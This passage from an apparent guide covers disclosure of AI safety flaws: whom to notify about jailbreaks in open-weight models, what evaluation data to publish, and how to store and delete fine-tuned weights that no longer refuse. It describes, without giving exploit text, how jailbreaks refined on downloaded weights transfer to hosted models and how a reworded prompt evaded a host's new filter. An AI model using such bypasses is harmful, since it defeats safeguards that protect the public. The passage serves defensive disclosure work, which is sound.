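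Public bodies fill only part of the gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes reports of security incidents, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and companies coordinate their response to a vulnerability. Neither is an obvious place to report what a model knows about biology. In Britain, *From bugs to bypasses*, by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, examines how software vulnerability disclosure might be adapted to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the two bodies have suggested principles for programmes that receive reports of bypasses, but that is different from receiving the reports.

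In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its own models. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process "internal and voluntary", and it doesn't give outsiders a new way to report misbehaviour. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they learn about.

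### Whom to tell about an open-weight model

Several groups can still reduce the harm from a flaw in released weights.

| Whom to tell | What they can still do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Correct the next version, protect its own hosted service and warn users | Copies people have downloaded |
| Hosts | Filter requests, switch to a corrected version or drop the model | People who run the model elsewhere |
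| Download sites | Add a warning or remove the files | Copies on other sites and private machines |
| Makers of derived models | Test their versions, rebuild them from corrected weights and warn customers | Earlier versions people have downloaded |
| Government institutes | Repeat the test, check similar models and warn defenders | The weights themselves |

Makers of derived models are the hardest to reach because there can be thousands of them, many anonymous. Their fine-tuning may also have reduced or worsened the flaw. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws inherited through fine-tuning to future work. An evaluator could start by contacting the makers of the most downloaded versions, and ask the download site to post a notice for the rest.

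Sometimes the suppliers of training data also need to know what was found. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an image model that readily produces synthetic child abuse images. Its data suppliers should check their collections for real abuse images, and companies that build on the model should test their own applications.

OpenAI's plan for handling serious software flaws is a useful guide to how much to tell each group. The company developed it while helping to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) explains that early notice depends on an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each participant receives only the information its job requires.

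On that principle, a host needs the text of a jailbreak to build a filter, but not the model's answers about pathogens. A company that makes DNA to order might need to know which organisms the model gives good advice on, but not the jailbreak. The evaluator should still tell only a few people at first, because even a vague warning can help someone find the flaw.

### Flaws that affect other companies' models

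A jailbreak that works on one language model can often work on others, including models from different developers. An attacker can therefore refine a jailbreak on downloaded weights, where no company can see the attempts, and then use it on a hosted model. An evaluator who finds a jailbreak on an open-weight model should consider warning the companies behind the main hosted models as well.

A researcher may be unable to check whether a harmful prompt works on other companies' models, because their terms may forbid the test. She can send each company the prompt, say that she hasn't tested it on their models, and let them run it. She can't count on the first company she tells to pass the warning on, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day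 or more.

If a jailbreak might transfer to hosted models, she has a good reason to wait 60 days before publishing it, even if she found it on weights that nobody can recall. The delay gives the companies that host those models time to block the attack.

### How much to publish

An evaluator can publish her methods and data in full, publish only the results, or share the sensitive material with a restricted group.

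The argument for full publication is that it lets other people check the work. If an evaluator reports only that a model answered 70 of 100 biology questions correctly, the developer can say that the questions were easy or the marking too generous, and readers can't settle the dispute. They also can't check the prompts or token limits she used. Bommasani and colleagues add that experience in computer security suggests keeping flaws secret is a poor way to protect AI systems.

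The argument against publishing evaluation data is that some of it is dangerous in itself. Correct answers about making a pathogen more harmful are useful to an attacker who never uses the model. A published attack on an open-weight model will still work on the same weights years later. Publishing the questions could also put them in future models' training data.

Restricted sharing lets others check some of the work without making everything public. The evaluator could give the questions to a government institute or another laboratory that can store them securely. If she publishes a hash of the question file, anyone who later receives the file can confirm that she hasn't changed it. But other readers have to trust the people she chose, and a hobbyist with no institution may never get access.

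Bommasani and colleagues think developers and researchers can usually publish general details of a risk, especially if other models have already shown it. For specific vulnerabilities, they want the people who can fix the problem to be told first. That approach works less well when nobody can fix the vulnerability. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and mentions open-weight models as a particular reason to do so.

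For most evaluations, the sensible choice is to treat each kind of material separately:

| Material | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Scores, refusal counts, margins of error and exact model version | Publish |
| Marking rules and a few harmless sample questions | Publish |
| Ordinary fine-tuning settings | Publish, because attackers already know them |
| A new and more effective attack | Publish an outline, and give details to those who can act on them |
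| Hazardous questions | Share with vetted checkers |
| Dangerous answers | Share only if a checker needs them |
| Modified weights | Keep private |

An embedded assessor may have less choice, since her agreement with the developer can limit what she publishes.

### The modified model left over from Plan B

After Plan B, the evaluator still has a copy of the model that mostly doesn't refuse. The Apache 2.0 license would let her share a modified gpt-oss. Publishing the weights of a modified Llama 3.3 would probably breach Meta's ban on helping others get around safety measures, so she would need Meta's permission for that as well as for the test.

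An evaluator has a reasonable case for sharing her modified weights when the licence allows it. Other researchers could repeat her measurements on the same weights, and attackers can already find thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face. But attackers could learn from her paper how good this particular model is at answering dangerous questions. If she had also trained it in a dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, she would be giving them something new. OpenAI kept its modified weights private, and an independent evaluator should normally do the same. If another laboratory needs to check her work, she can share the weights privately or help it repeat the fine-tuning.

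The dangerous part can be a small file, so it needs to be stored carefully. With LoRA, common settings for a model of Llama 3.3's size produce a file of about 400 megabytes, which anyone can combine with the public weights. It fits on a USB stick and can easily end up in an automatic backup. She should encrypt it from the start, keep it off shared drives and record who can open it.

Once her paper has been reviewed, she has little reason to keep the weights, because she could rebuild a similar model for about $566 in computing at the prices used for Plan B's budget. She should delete the final version, the intermediate versions saved during training, and any copies on rented servers or colleagues' machines. If she encrypted every copy, destroying the keys will make any she missed unreadable. The training script and data need the same protection if they contain a new attack, because a thief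 could use them to rebuild the model.

### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a university laboratory runs Plans A and B on its own copy of gpt-oss-120b, whose licence allows both. As in Plan B's worked example, correct answers rise from 15 to 70 after fine-tuning. During the work, a researcher also finds a prompt that makes the original model answer most of the questions it had refused.

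The laboratory spends five days checking both findings. It repeats the runs on a fresh download, asks an outside expert to re-mark a sample of the answers, and records the file's hash, the precision and the settings. It then writes separate reports, because hosts can block the jailbreak but nobody can stop people from fine-tuning their own copies.

On day 6, the laboratory sends the jailbreak to OpenAI, which made the model and hosts others that may share the weakness. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents, so the laboratory asks which team handles jailbreaks. It also writes to the main hosts of gpt-oss and to Anthropic and Google, telling the last two that it hasn't tried the prompt on their models. AISI receives both reports. In each message, the laboratory leaves out the model's dangerous answers and says that it plans to publish on day 66.

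Two weeks later, a host replies that it has added a filter and invites the laboratory to test it. The laboratory gets the invitation in writing, since the host's terms might otherwise forbid the test. The filter stops the original prompt but misses a reworded one, which the laboratory also sends to the host. OpenAI confirms that the jailbreak works on one of its hosted models and asks for ten more days to finish a fix, while another company never answers.

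The laboratory publishes the tampering result on day 66 as planned, because no one is preparing a fix that a delay would help. The paper gives the scores, the fine-tuning settings and a hash of the question file. The laboratory agrees to OpenAI's request and describes the jailbreak in general terms on day 76. It withholds the exact prompt, which still works on every downloaded copy.

When a reader questions the marking, AISI checks the question file against the published hash and marks a sample of the answers itself. The laboratory then deletes the modified weights and the dangerous answers. It keeps the questions and the training script in encrypted storage so it can rebuild the model if someone disputes the scores again.
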